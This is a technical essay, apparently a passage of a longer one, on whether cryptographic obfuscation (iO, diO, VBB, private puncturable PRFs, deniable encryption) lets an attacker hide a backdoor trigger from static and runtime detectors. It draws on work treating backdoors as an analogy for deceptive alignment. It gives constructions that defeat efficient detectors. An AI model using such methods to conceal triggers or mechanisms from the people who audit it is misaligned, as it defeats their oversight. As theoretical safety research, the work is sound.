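iO protects only pairs of programs that agree on every input, and a backdoored program disagrees with its reference function at the trigger. Barak and colleagues also defined two stronger kinds of obfuscation. Differing-inputs obfuscation covers programs that differ somewhere, as long as nobody can find where. Virtual black-box obfuscation makes a program's code no more useful than the ability to run it. An attacker whose backdoor fails against a runtime detector might hope that one of these would save it.

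### Differences that nobody can find

Differing-inputs obfuscation (diO) starts with a sampler, an efficient algorithm that produces two circuits A and B and some auxiliary information, aux. Aux stands for whatever else an observer knows. Garg, Gentry and colleagues, in *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption* (2014), use a definition with a premise and a guarantee:

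- Premise: every efficient algorithm that receives A, B and aux has a negligible chance of finding an input x with A(x) ≠ B(x).
- Guarantee: every efficient algorithm D has negligible advantage | Pr[D(O(A), aux) = 1] − Pr[D(O(B), aux) = 1] |.

A general-purpose diO is an efficient, behaviour-preserving obfuscator O whose guarantee holds for every sampler that satisfies the premise. Ishai, Pandey and Sahai emphasise that aux appears in both conditions and that the sampler generates it together with the programs. diO implies iO because equivalent circuits have no differing input to find.

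In the premise, the searcher has A and B in plain form, so C0 and C2 don't satisfy it even in the 100-bit version, because C2's code contains the trigger x*. But the attacker can replace C2 with an equivalent circuit, C2′. Let g be a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same value. C2′ stores y = g(x*) and flips C0's output whenever g(x) = y, so finding x* from its code requires inverting g.

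With enough padding and no auxiliary information, C0 and C2′ satisfy the premise, so diO makes their obfuscations indistinguishable. It also protects C2 itself. C2 and C2′ are equivalent, so their obfuscations are indistinguishable too, and an obfuscated C2 is therefore indistinguishable from an obfuscated C0. Barak and colleagues' original definition already includes this step. It requires that if someone can tell O(A) from O(B), a differing input can be found from any pair of circuits equivalent to A and B, including pairs that hide the trigger well.

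This is enough to prevent static detection. Suppose an auditor has a plain copy of C0 and a thousand obfuscated programs, 999 made from C0 and one from C2. No efficient test can identify the tampered program with probability noticeably higher than one in a thousand.

### Handing over the trigger

A runtime detector also receives x*, which makes x* part of aux. The premise then fails because an algorithm can copy a differing input from aux, so storing g(x*) instead of x* no longer helps.

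No behaviour-preserving obfuscator could give the guarantee here anyway, because D can run the obfuscated program on x* and compare the answer with C0's.

Choosing other circuits doesn't restore the premise. By definition, a backdoored function disagrees with its reference function at the trigger, so anyone who has the trigger has a differing input. If the reference function is secret, detection may be hard because the detector may have nothing to compare the answer with. But diO still gives no guarantee, because the searcher in its premise receives both circuits.

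### What iO already gives

For backdoors with few triggers, diO adds nothing to iO even against static detectors. *On Extractability Obfuscation* (Boyle, Chung and Pass, 2014) proves that any iO for polynomial-size circuits already provides a slightly relaxed version of diO for pairs of circuits that differ on at most polynomially many inputs.

The proof turns a distinguisher into a search algorithm. Suppose A and B differ on one unknown input x*, and an efficient algorithm D distinguishes iO(A) from iO(B) with advantage ε. The proof builds an intermediate circuit C that behaves like A on the first half of the inputs and like B on the second half. Since A and B differ only at x*, C is equivalent to one of them. D can't distinguish iO(C) from the obfuscation of that equivalent circuit, so it must distinguish iO(C) from the obfuscation of the other circuit with advantage close to ε.

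The search algorithm obfuscates all three circuits many times, runs D on the results, and sees which pair D can separate. This shows which half contains x*. With C0 as A and C2 as B, the search takes three rounds:

| Round | Intermediate circuit | Equivalent to | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C0 on 000–011, C2 on 100–111 | C2 | x* starts with 1 |
| 2 | C0 on 000–101, C2 on 110–111 | C0 | x* starts with 10 |
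| 3 | C0 on 000–100, C2 on 101–111 | C2 | x* = 101 |

Finding a 100-bit trigger takes 100 rounds. If D's advantage is 1%, a million obfuscations of each circuit are more than enough to distinguish that advantage from one near zero. So if x* is infeasible to find, D can't exist.

With several differing inputs, the intermediate circuit may not be equivalent to either of the circuits it lies between, and D's advantage can split between the two halves. If the advantage halved at every step, it would soon be too small to measure. Boyle and colleagues observe that the differing inputs are also divided between the halves. If D starts with advantage ε and there are d differing inputs, then in at least one half the advantage per differing input is still about ε/d or more. The search follows every branch where the advantage stays large enough, and there are only polynomially many of these.

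This argument fails if the number of differing inputs is more than polynomial. Each changed input might then add only a negligible amount to D's advantage, as in a hybrid argument with exponentially many steps. Boyle and colleagues leave this case open. It includes backdoors based on digital signatures, which have a separate trigger for every signed message.

For a single trigger, though, iO and a suitable one-way function are enough to defeat static detection. The identity map is a valid iO for the class containing only C0 and C2, but it is not a counterexample because the proof requires an iO that also covers the intermediate circuits.

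### Doubts about the general notion

Cryptographers wanted diO for reasons unrelated to backdoors. For example, Boyle and colleagues use it with other cryptographic tools to obfuscate programs with loops without first unrolling them into circuits. The obfuscated code then grows with the length of the program but not with its running time.

Garg and colleagues give a reason to doubt that general-purpose diO exists. They consider two circuits that each contain the public key of a signature scheme and take a message and a signature as input. The first circuit always outputs 0, while the second outputs 1 if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise. Finding an input where they differ therefore requires a valid signature, which is infeasible to forge from the public key.

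The auxiliary information is itself an obfuscated program, which contains the secret signing key. It works as follows:

1. It takes any circuit P of bounded size as input.
2. It computes a short hash of P's code and signs the hash.
3. It runs P on the hash and the signature, and outputs only P's one-bit answer.

This program takes an obfuscation of either circuit and outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so it distinguishes them perfectly. But each run reveals only one bit about a new signature. Garg and colleagues show that someone who can only run the program can't recover a valid signature.

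The conjecture is that this particular program can be obfuscated so that it hides the signatures even from people who read its code. If so, it is infeasible to find an input on which the two circuits differ, yet their obfuscations can still be told apart. General-purpose diO with auxiliary information therefore can't exist if the conjecture holds.

Garg and colleagues couldn't prove which of the two is false, but they found the conjecture more believable. If general-purpose diO exists, there must be an efficient way to extract a valid signature from the obfuscated signing program, and anyone could check that the extraction works. They knew of no such attack on the candidate obfuscators of the time. Dropping the auxiliary information would avoid this counterexample, but they knew of no applications of diO without it.

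The counterexample matters less for detection, because an auditor is unlikely to have an obfuscated program that contains the attacker's signing key. Garg and colleagues agree that diO may still hold for particular circuits with particular auxiliary information. Their result is also compatible with Boyle and colleagues' theorem, since the two circuits in the counterexample differ on exponentially many inputs.

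### Code no more useful than queries

Virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation is a more ambitious goal. For every efficient algorithm A that reads the obfuscated program and outputs one bit, there must be an efficient simulator S that does as well by only running the program. Formally,

| Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[Sᶜ = 1] |

must be negligible for every circuit C. Here Sᶜ means that S knows C's size and can choose inputs and see C's outputs, but can't read its code.

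A is limited to one bit of output because, with longer outputs, it could print the program it received, and S would have to write an equivalent program using only queries. S can do this only for functions that are learnable from queries.

Even the one-bit version is impossible in general. Barak and colleagues prove this with a program that recognises its own code. Choose two secret random strings α and β of k bits each, and write a program F with two parts:

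- The lock outputs β on the input α, and a string of zeros on every other input.
- The recogniser takes the code of any program P, runs P on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Otherwise it outputs 0.

An extra input bit selects whether F runs the lock or the recogniser. Anyone who has F's code, even obfuscated, can extract the lock's code and run the recogniser on it. The recogniser outputs 1 because it tests only what the lock's code does, which obfuscation preserves.

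Let G be the same program as F, except that its lock outputs zeros on every input. The same experiment on G gives 0, unless β is all zeros. So anyone with the code can easily learn one bit, whether the program is F or G.

Someone who can only run the program would have to guess α, or submit a program that happens to map α to β, to notice the difference. With k = 128 and a billion queries, their chance of success is below 10⁻²⁹. The simulator has only this kind of access, so it can't match someone who reads the code.

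The proof needs an extra step for circuits because a circuit accepts inputs of only one length, and the obfuscated lock may be too long for the recogniser. Barak and colleagues give the recogniser an encryption key. The recogniser outputs the bits of α in encrypted form, performs operations such as AND and OR on encrypted bits, and outputs α when given an encryption of β. Anyone with the lock's circuit can use these operations to evaluate it on the encrypted α gate by gate, then submit the encrypted result.

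This encryption requires one-way functions, but an efficient VBB obfuscator would imply that they exist. It follows, without any unproved assumption, that no efficient obfuscator achieves VBB security for all circuits.

### If VBB held for one function

The impossibility proof uses functions designed to defeat obfuscation, so VBB obfuscation may still be possible for other functions. Barak and colleagues point out that functions that can be learned exactly from queries are easy to obfuscate, because the obfuscator can learn the function that way and output the result. Garg and colleagues think VBB security may also be achievable for specific functions, unless there is an obvious attack that uses the program's code as an input.

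Suppose VBB security holds for some reference function and its backdoored versions, even against an observer who also has the input under test. Then every white-box detector has a black-box counterpart that is about as good. Barak and colleagues don't discuss anomaly detection, but this follows from their definition. A detector reads the program and the input and outputs one bit, accept or reject. The simulator can only run the program, but it accepts with almost the same probability as the detector.

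Differing-inputs or virtual black-box obfuscation doesn't prevent detection of the backdoor when the reference function is learnable. For example, if the function is x1 AND x3 AND x7, relearning it from a thousand random inputs still catches the trigger, because relearning doesn't use the model's code.

Black-box access hides the trigger when the reference function is pseudorandom. Let the reference function have one-bit outputs, and let the backdoored version flip its output at a random trigger x*. A black-box detector is given either the original function and a random input, or the flipped function and x*.

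If the original function were random, the detector could only guess, because flipping one output of a random truth table gives another random truth table. An efficient algorithm that can only query a pseudorandom function can't distinguish it from a random one, so with a pseudorandom function the detector does at most negligibly better than guessing. It can run the program on x* and get an answer, but it can't tell from the answers on other inputs whether that answer is correct.

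It may not be possible to obfuscate a pseudorandom function this well. Barak and colleagues construct some pseudorandom functions for which VBB obfuscation is impossible. Garg and colleagues report an earlier result that no pseudorandom function can have VBB security against observers with arbitrary auxiliary information. The auxiliary information in that result is an obfuscated circuit made for the purpose, whereas a runtime detector receives only an input. VBB security is therefore not ruled out in this setting, but it is an additional assumption. Christiano and colleagues avoid this assumption by combining iO with a punctured key, which works on every input except the trigger.

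### What an attacker has to hide

A backdoor that changes the output has to hide three things from a runtime detector:

| What must stay hidden | How a detector wins otherwise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The correct value at the trigger | It predicts the value from the model's other answers and compares | Relearning x1 AND x3 AND x7 |
| The mechanism in the code | It reads the key or finds the special case | A pseudorandom function with a visible line that flips the output at x* |
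| The unusualness of the input | It recognises triggers without looking at the model | Triggers that all begin with twenty zeros, when normal inputs are random |

Obfuscation addresses only the second. It can stop the code from revealing the correct value, but it leaves the model's answers unchanged, so it can't make a predictable value unpredictable. Whether the value is predictable depends on the reference function. Obfuscation doesn't change the input either, so an input that looks unusual on its own still looks unusual. In the example with twenty zeros, a detector can catch every trigger without examining the program, with a false alarm on about one normal input in a million.

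Christiano and colleagues' random functions with one listed exception show that an attacker must hide the code as well as the correct value. If an anomaly leaves the output unchanged, as when C1 uses wire e on 110, there is no wrong value to notice, so the attacker has to hide only the mechanism and the fact that the input is unusual.

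## Adding one-way functions to obfuscation

A pseudorandom reference function hides the correct value at the trigger from a detector that only runs the program, but a white-box detector can also look for the key in the code. Christiano and colleagues address this by combining iO with a punctured key. They use this to prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if iO and one-way functions both exist (Theorem 5.5).

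The proof describes an attacker whose backdoored function differs from the original on exactly one of the 2ⁿ inputs. No polynomial-time detector wins the runtime detection game against this attacker with probability noticeably above one half. The definition of "efficiently defendable" lets the defender require that the backdoor affect less than some polynomially small fraction of inputs, but this attacker meets any such requirement once n is large enough, because its backdoor affects only a 2⁻ⁿ fraction.

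A detector with unlimited time would still succeed. Suppose n = 100 and a million bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class. Theorem 4.1's bound of 15dε on the failure probability is then about 10⁻²³. So the program and the input together contain enough information to recognise the trigger, but no efficient algorithm can extract it.

### Puncturing a key

A puncturable pseudorandom function F has an extra algorithm that takes a key K and an input x*, and returns a punctured key, written K{x*}. The punctured key has two properties:

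- On every input other than x*, it gives the same value as K.
- An efficient observer who has K{x*} and x* can't tell the true value F(K, x*) from a random string of the same length.

Christiano and colleagues credit three papers from 2013 and 2014 with the observation that one-way functions are enough to build such a function. The tree construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali already works. To puncture K at 101, one deletes K and keeps the value at each node where the path from the root to 101 could have turned the other way:

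| Node kept | How to compute it from K | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | G0(K) | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| 11 | G1(G1(K)) | 110, 111 |
| 100 | G0(G0(G1(K))) | 100 |

Anyone can use these three values to compute the function on the seven inputs other than 101. The punctured key contains 100 values for 100-bit inputs.

We can show that the value at 101 looks random by working down from the top of the tree. The punctured key doesn't contain K, so the two halves of G(K), which are the values at nodes 0 and 1, look like independent random strings. The key doesn't contain the value at node 1 either, so the values at nodes 10 and 11 also look random. It also lacks the value at node 10, so the same is true of the values at 100 and 101. Once these three pairs are replaced with random strings, the value at 101 is a random string unrelated to anything in the punctured key.

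The backdoor proof needs only one output bit, so F(K, x) will now stand for the first bit of the value at x.

### The three programs

The attacker chooses a random key K and the uniform distribution over n-bit inputs. Let C be the circuit that contains K and outputs F(K, x) on input x. The original function is f = iO(C).

The referee then draws the trigger x*. The attacker punctures K at x*, writes a circuit that uses the punctured key everywhere except at x*, and stores the wrong bit for x* itself. Obfuscating this circuit gives f*. The proof also uses an intermediate program, f′, that nobody in the game ever builds:

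| Program | Key inside, before obfuscation | Answer at x* |
|---|---|---|
| f | K | F(K, x*), computed from K |
| f′ | K{x*} | F(K, x*), stored as a bit |
| f* | K{x*} | 1 − F(K, x*), stored as a bit |

The attacker pads all the circuits to the same size before obfuscating them. Obfuscation preserves behaviour, so f and f* disagree only at x*, which makes f* a valid backdoored function even for ε = 2⁻ⁿ.

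In the game, the attacker chooses f, whereas in the proof K is random. The conclusion still holds, because the attacker knows the detector's strategy and can choose a K for which the detector does at least as badly as it does on average.

### The three steps

The proof connects the two cases that the detector must tell apart, where x is a fresh random input:

(f, x) ≡ (f, x*) ≈ (f′, x*) ≈ (f*, x*)

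The first step needs no assumption. The attacker builds f before the referee draws x*, so x and x* are both uniformly random and independent of f, and the pairs (f, x) and (f, x*) have exactly the same distribution.

The second step uses the security of iO, which applies because the circuits inside f and f′ have equal size and agree on every input. They agree even on x*, where one computes the correct bit and the other looks it up. The detector also has x*, which the notes in the iO game can include.

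The third step changes the output at x*, so iO's security can't justify it. Puncturing does. Suppose a detector rejects (f′, x*) half the time and (f*, x*) 60% of the time. Someone who has K{x*}, x* and a mystery bit b wants to know whether b is the true value F(K, x*) or the result of a coin toss. They store b as the answer at x*, obfuscate the resulting circuit, and run the detector on it:

- If b is the true value, the detector sees f′ and rejects 50% of the time.
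- If b is a coin toss, the detector sees f′ half the time and f* the other half, so it rejects 55% of the time.

The difference would let the tester tell the true value from a random bit, which puncturing rules out. The obfuscator must be efficient for this step, because the tester has to run it, but it doesn't need to be secure.

If no efficient algorithm has an advantage above α in the iO game, or above β in telling the true value from a random bit, then adding the errors in the chain shows that the detector's advantage is at most α + 2β. The random labelled examples that the game provides don't help the detector, because it has the program and can produce such examples itself.

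Without puncturing, the proof would fail at the third step, where it would have to replace the correct bit at x* with the wrong one while K was still in the code. Neither assumption justifies that change. Sahai and Waters described this combination of iO with a punctured key in 2014, and Christiano and colleagues note that several earlier proofs use it.

### The same program on both sides

In the runtime detection game, the program changes along with the input, so the theorem doesn't immediately apply to the fixed-model variant. The following extension uses the same steps as Christiano and colleagues' paper but doesn't appear in it.

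Give the detector a fresh random input x instead of x*. The second and third steps still work, because anyone who can run the test with x* can just as easily draw x and use that. So (f, x) ≈ (f*, x). Theorem 5.5 says that (f, x) ≈ (f*, x*). Together they give

(f*, x) ≈ (f, x) ≈ (f*, x*)

and the program at both ends is f*. A detector with one fixed, backdoored program therefore can't tell whether its input is a normal one or the trigger. The first half of the chain also shows that the backdoor is statically undetectable, since f* looks like f to someone who has no trigger.

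Seeing the trigger next to normal inputs doesn't help the detector either. Suppose it gets f* and a shuffled list of 100 inputs, one of which is the trigger x*. If it picked out x* noticeably more than 1% of the time, it would do the same given f instead of f*, since the two programs are indistinguishable even to someone who knows x*. But f has no connection to x*, so with f the detector picks x* exactly 1% of the time.

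These probabilities are averages over the choice of K, x* and the obfuscator's coin tosses. For a particular f*, a detector that stores x* still works perfectly. Programs with many hidden triggers can avoid this weakness.

If the special case at x* returns the correct answer, one-way functions aren't needed. For the intermediate program f′, the chain is

(f′, x) ≈ (f, x) ≡ (f, x*) ≈ (f′, x*)

and both approximate steps rely only on iO. Nothing in this chain uses the pseudorandomness of F, so the reference function can be as simple as x1 AND x3 AND x7. iO alone can therefore hide from a detector that the source circuit of a fixed program handled one random input by a separate route, as long as the route leads to the usual answer.

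### What breaks the proof

The third step assumes that the detector doesn't know the correct value at x*. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender with the unpunctured key K could easily detect the trigger by computing F(K, x*) and comparing it with the program's output. An old copy of f or a correct label for x* from another source would work just as well.

The correct value must also be hard to work out from the program's other answers. Suppose the attacker replaces the pseudorandom function with x1 AND x3 AND x7. The first two steps still hold, but the third fails, because relearning almost certainly reveals the correct bit at x*. Correcting the value at that one input also defeats the attacker, and a detector can do this for low-degree polynomials. Christiano and colleagues mention concurrent work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, which gives efficient black-box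 methods for recovering good answers when the function is almost linear or almost a polynomial.

The first step requires the trigger to come from the same distribution as normal inputs, so it fails if the triggers look unusual in themselves. The proof works for any distribution, uniform or not, that one can sample efficiently, provided no single input is likely.

The trigger must also be independent of the key. Suppose the program outputs 1 to approve a loan and 0 to reject it, and the attacker only wants to turn rejections into approvals. The attacker then uses only triggers for which F(K, x*) = 0. The program approves every trigger but only half of normal inputs, so a detector that flags every approval catches all triggers but also flags half of normal inputs.

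That detector isn't much use, though, and looking more closely at the approved inputs can't improve it. Suppose a detector could distinguish approved triggers from approved normal inputs. Since it can check whether the program approves an input, it could use the same test when the trigger is uniformly random, and would have at least about half that advantage there. The fixed-model extension rules this out. Comparing only approved inputs is what matters for the vault, where the owner already knows that the diamond appears safe and wants to know why.

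Theorem 5.5 therefore shows that an attacker can hide a trigger in some polynomial-size circuits, namely ones that compute random-looking functions. It does not show that every obfuscated model can hide one. A useful model's answers usually follow some pattern, so to apply the theorem to such a model, one would have to show that its correct answers at the triggers are as hard to predict as pseudorandom bits.

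### Hiding the puncture without iO

A footnote in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests that a private puncturable pseudorandom function might also be enough for the construction. This would replace iO with a much more specialised tool.

In f*, iO hides both that the key is punctured and at which input. An ordinary punctured key reveals that input, because anyone who finds values for nodes 0, 11 and 100 can see that only 101 is missing. A private punctured key reveals nothing about the punctured input.

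Boneh, Lewi and Wu introduced private puncturable PRFs and built them from powerful tools, including iO. *Private Puncturable PRFs From Standard Lattice Assumptions* (Boneh, Kim and Montgomery, 2017) gave the first construction from learning with errors (LWE) and a related lattice problem, the one-dimensional short integer solution problem. In its definition of privacy, an observer names an input x*, then receives a key punctured either at x* or at the all-zeros input. The observer can ask for the function's value at any input except those two. The function is private if no efficient observer can tell which key it received.

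This definition fits the detection game closely. Let f be the program that runs with a key punctured at the all-zeros input, and let f* be the program that runs with the same master key punctured at x*. (The attacker can't use the master key itself for f, because it has a different format from a punctured key.) Then

(f, x) ≡ (f, x*) ≈ (f*, x*)

No step in this chain uses an obfuscator. The first step holds because x and x* are both random and independent of f. The second is the privacy guarantee, which holds even against observers who know x*.

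Peikert and Shiehian (2018), *Privately Constraining and Programming PRFs, the LWE Way*, gives probably the easiest construction to picture. For each input, the master key computes a number modulo some large q, and rounding that number gives the output. Someone with the master key can issue a "shifted" key, which computes the same number plus a little noise and a secret shift that depends on the input. The shifted key contains an encrypted description of the shift, and the user adds the shift to the result without decrypting the description. For a punctured key, the shift is zero everywhere except at x*.

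As a toy example, let q = 1,000, and let the output bit be 0 if the number is closer to 0 (or 1,000) than to 500, and 1 otherwise:

| | Ordinary input | Trigger x* |
|---|---|---|
| Number from the master key | 137 | 820 |
| True output | 0 | 0 |
| Secret shift | 0 | 790 |
| Noise | 3 | 2 |
| Number from the shifted key, modulo 1,000 | 140 | 612 |
| Output of the shifted key | 0 | **1** |

Rounding removes the noise unless the number is very close to 250 or 750, where a small error could change the output. In the real construction, q is so large that the number almost never falls that close. The proof that no efficient algorithm can find an input where it does relies on a version of the short integer solution problem. The shifted key may still give wrong answers on a few inputs besides x*, but a random input is extremely unlikely to be one of them.

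The user of the key does the same calculation on every input and never sees whether the shift was zero. If LWE is hard and the encryption is secure, the key is indistinguishable from one made without knowing the shift.

### One key at a time

These lattice constructions are secure only against someone who has a single punctured key. Puncturing allows no stronger security, because two keys punctured at different inputs together give the true value everywhere. Single-key security is enough for the detection game, where the defender receives either f or f*, never both. A defender with both could compare their answers anyway.

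Canetti and Chen also gave a construction from LWE in 2017, using very different techniques. It can disable a key on any set of inputs that a polynomial-size formula can describe, while hiding which set it is. Brakerski, Tsabary, Vaikuntanathan and Wee then extended this to sets described by arbitrary polynomial-size circuits. All of these schemes guarantee security only against an observer with one key. Peikert and Shiehian explain this limit with a result they attribute to Canetti and Chen, that a scheme of this general kind would imply iO if it stayed secure against an observer with even two keys.

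Boneh and colleagues prove security when the observer names the punctured input before seeing anything else. They can remove this restriction only by making stronger hardness assumptions. Yang (2023) constructs a private puncturable function from standard lattice assumptions that stays secure when the observer makes its choices along the way. The detection game doesn't need this stronger property, since the referee draws the trigger at random without looking at the key.

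### Making the altered bit differ

Besides privacy, the argument requires that f*'s answer at x* differ from the true one, because otherwise f* isn't a valid backdoored function. Puncturing guarantees that the true value at x* looks random to someone with the punctured key, but not that the punctured key gives a wrong answer there. The footnote leaves this step unproved. The rest of this argument is a sketch based on the published definitions and isn't in the papers.

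With one-bit outputs, the punctured key's output at x* is wrong about half the time. If it were right noticeably more or less often than that, someone with the punctured key could use it to predict the true bit. When the output is right, f* isn't valid and the defender wins automatically. A defender that always accepts therefore wins about three quarters of all games, because it wins the half in which it receives f and about half of the rest.

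No efficient defender can win noticeably more than three quarters of the games. Such a defender accepts f and f* about equally often, so it would win only half the time without the invalid cases, and those make up only a quarter of all games. This seems to show that polynomial-size circuits aren't efficiently defendable, because the definition requires detectors whose confidence can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

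To reduce the defender's chance of success to one half, the attacker needs to control the answer at x*. A privately programmable pseudorandom function lets whoever issues the key choose that answer, so the attacker would program the value 1 − F(K, x*). Boneh, Lewi and Wu built such a function from iO, and Peikert and Shiehian gave the first construction from any other assumption.

The privacy definition covers only a programmed value that is drawn at random and hidden from the observer. The attacker's value depends on the true one, so the definition doesn't cover it. In principle, a key programmed with the opposite of the true bit could look different from a key programmed with a random bit.

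For one-bit outputs, it seems possible to rule this out using the weaker of Peikert and Shiehian's two security definitions. It compares two packages:

- The real package contains a key programmed at x* with a random bit, together with the true bit F(K, x*).
- The simulated package contains a key that somebody made without knowing x*, together with the result of a coin toss.

No efficient observer can tell these packages apart, even if it chose x* itself. Suppose we discard every package in which the accompanying bit equals the key's own answer at x*. An observer can do this without help, and about half of each kind remain, so the remaining packages are still indistinguishable. The remaining real keys are exactly those programmed with the opposite of the true bit. The remaining simulated keys are distributed as before, because the coin toss was independent of them.

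So the attacker's key looks like one made without knowledge of x*, and such a key can't help anyone recognise x*. If f uses a key programmed at some other random input, that key looks simulated too, and the defender's chance of winning falls to about one half. The same reasoning gives the fixed-model version, with f* on both sides. A complete proof would have to account for the rare inputs where noise makes the keys disagree.

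If the details work out, LWE and the short integer solution problem would be enough to defeat runtime detection for general circuits, without the other assumptions behind Jain and colleagues' obfuscator. But private puncturing hides only the puncture in a pseudorandom function's key, not the rest of a program that uses the key, whereas iO can be applied to the whole program.

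## One fixed program with inputs that cannot be told apart

A detector that stores x* can fail on a program with an enormous number of triggers if nobody can recognise the triggers. Sahai and Waters built such a program in 2014 as part of an encryption scheme. Functional encryption, a different cryptographic tool, leaves the program public and hides the input.

### Deniable encryption

Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. Encryption also uses randomness, so the same message has many possible ciphertexts.

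Suppose a voter sends an encrypted 1, and someone later forces the voter to reveal the message and the random coins used to encrypt it. With ordinary encryption the voter can't lie, because the coercer can rerun the encryption and compare the ciphertexts. A deniable scheme lets the voter produce fake coins that make the same ciphertext look like an encryption of 0.

Sahai and Waters do this with two obfuscated programs, Encrypt and Explain, which everyone can have. Agrawal and Ratnakar (2021), in *Deniable Encryption from iO*, go through both in detail. Encrypt takes a message bit m and a random string u, which it splits into two parts, u[1] and u[2]. It contains an ordinary public key and the keys of three puncturable pseudorandom functions, F1, F2 and F3. It has two branches:

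- The hidden branch computes F3(u[1]) XOR u[2] and reads the result as a triple (m′, c′, r′). If m′ = m and F2(m′, c′, r′) = u[1], Encrypt outputs c′.
- Otherwise, the ordinary branch computes coins x = F1(m, u) and uses them to encrypt m under the ordinary public key.

XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ, so applying it twice with the same string changes nothing.

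Explain takes a message m, a ciphertext c and a short random string r. A pseudorandom generator stretches r to twice its length, which gives r′. Explain then computes

α = F2(m, c, r′)

β = F3(α) XOR (m, c, r′)

and outputs e = (α, β). When Encrypt receives m and e, it undoes the XOR, recovers the triple, finds that F2 of the triple is α, and outputs c.

As a toy example, let m = 1, c = 01 and r′ = 1, so the triple is 1011. Suppose F2(1011) = 0110 and F3(0110) = 0011. Then α = 0110 and β = 0011 XOR 1011 = 1000. Given α and β, Encrypt computes F3(α) XOR β = 0011 XOR 1000 = 1011, reads off the triple, and outputs 01. If we flip the last bit of β, Encrypt gets 1010 instead. F2 never maps two triples to the same value, so F2(1010) can't be 0110, and Encrypt uses the ordinary branch.

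In the real scheme, u[1] has more than 5λ bits, where λ is the security parameter. With λ = 128, a random string activates the hidden branch with probability below 2⁻⁶⁴⁰. But for each message and ciphertext, 2²⁵⁶ strings activate it, one for each value of r′. The Explain program can produce up to 2¹²⁸ of these.

### Why the trigger looks random

In the security game, Encrypt uses a random string u* to turn a message m* into a ciphertext c*. Explain then produces a string e* for m* and c*. An observer receives both obfuscated programs, c*, and either u* or e*, and has to say which string it got. Encrypt turns m* into c* with either string, but it takes its ordinary branch on u* and its hidden branch on e*.

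This is an instance of the fixed-model variant. M is the obfuscated Encrypt program, normal inputs contain random strings, and anomalous inputs contain strings made by Explain. The observer can use Explain to make any number of labelled triggers.

The proof changes the game in small steps that no efficient observer can notice:

| Change | Justification |
|---|---|
| Encrypt gets a new first line that outputs c* if it receives m* with u* or e*, and a key for F1 punctured at both inputs | iO |
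| The coins used to make c* become truly random | Puncturing of F1 |
| The string r′ inside e* becomes truly random | Pseudorandom generator |
| Encrypt skips the hidden branch when u[1] matches the first part of u* or e*, and both programs get a key for F3 punctured at those two values | iO |
| The second part of e* becomes truly random | Puncturing of F3 |
| Both programs get a key for F2 punctured at the triple inside e* | iO |
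| The first part of e* becomes truly random | Puncturing of F2 |

Each of the three iO steps requires the old and new programs to agree on every input. They clearly do in the first step, because Encrypt already output c* on both inputs.

The next one depends on the random r′, which lies outside the generator's range except with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. When r′ is outside that range, Explain can never produce the triple inside e*, so it doesn't need the values that puncturing removes. Encrypt doesn't need them either. F2 maps only one triple to the first part of e*, so only e* could take the hidden branch with that first part, and the new line already handles e*. The first part of u* is random, and F2's outputs are so sparse that it almost certainly isn't one of them.

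By the end, u* and e* are both uniformly random and the programs treat them identically, so the observer can only guess. The proof uses iO and tools that can be built from one-way functions.

Seeing more strings doesn't help the observer tell the two kinds apart. The observer can make samples of both kinds, so a hybrid argument extends the result to any polynomial number of samples. A list of known triggers therefore doesn't help a detector.

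### A ciphertext with the wrong contents

Explain also works on a ciphertext that encrypts the other message. Suppose the voter encrypts 1 to get c, then runs Explain on the message 0 and the ciphertext c to get e. Encrypt outputs c when given 0 and e, even though c decrypts to 1.

Two facts together make this lie undetectable without the secret key. Agrawal and Ratnakar show that encryptions of 0 and 1 remain indistinguishable when both programs are public, so c looks like an encryption of 0. The coins Explain returns for a genuine encryption of 0 look like the ones used to create it.

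This is closer to the diamond in the vault, because the output looks right even though what it represents is wrong. Someone with the secret key can decrypt c and see the mismatch, much as someone who opens the vault can check the diamond.

### Making other programs explainable

Dachman-Soled, Katz and Rao, in *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable, Multiparty Computation in Constant Rounds*, apply the method to any efficient randomised algorithm, not only encryption, again using iO and one-way functions. Their compiler produces a new version of the algorithm and a matching Explain program. On every input, the new version's outputs have almost exactly the same distribution as the original's. Explain takes an input and an output and returns coins that make the new version produce that output on that input.

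Explain was designed for security proofs about joint computations in which an attacker may later seize the participants' computers and read the random coins they used. The proof has to invent plausible coins and uses Explain to do so, but nobody has Explain when the computation is actually run.

The security guarantee is slightly weaker than the one for encryption, because the observer must choose the input before seeing the compiled program. It also covers only coins that explain an honestly produced output. If an attacker used Explain to force an output that no honest run would produce, a detector might recognise the output itself.

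The coins must also be long enough to hold a trigger, which includes an encoded copy of the input and output. Dachman-Soled and colleagues use 7λ + 3(ℓin + ℓout) + ℓr bits, where ℓin, ℓout and ℓr are the lengths of the original input, output and coins. With λ = 128 and 1,000 bits for each of the three lengths, that is 7,896 bits. The method therefore applies to programs that accept long random strings from outside, and not to programs that draw their own coins, where an attacker has no way to insert the trigger.

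### Does this answer Christiano's request?

If we fix the message and keep only one bit of the ciphertext, Encrypt seems to provide what Christiano asked for, which is two distinct mechanisms with no known efficient discriminator. The hidden branch copies an answer out of the input, while the ordinary branch computes one. Given the obfuscated program, no efficient algorithm can determine which branch a given string would take.

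An efficient discriminator does exist, because anyone with the keys of F2 and F3 can run the hidden branch's check directly. Whoever set up the scheme had those keys, and if they deleted them, nobody knows a discriminator any more. Encrypt is therefore good evidence that one can't always find a discriminator by studying a program, but it doesn't show that a program can lack one. It also doesn't rule out Christiano's weaker goal, since the keys could serve as the hint.

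One objection to the example is that the obfuscated program may no longer contain two distinct mechanisms. The proof gives this objection some support. After the proof's first step, Encrypt handles u* and e* with the same line, which looks up c*. By iO, the obfuscation of this version is indistinguishable from the obfuscation of the real one. So someone who holds the obfuscated program and one of these strings can't rule out that the source code handled both strings identically. On this view, the two branches only reflect how Sahai and Waters wrote the program, so a detector can ignore them without missing anything.

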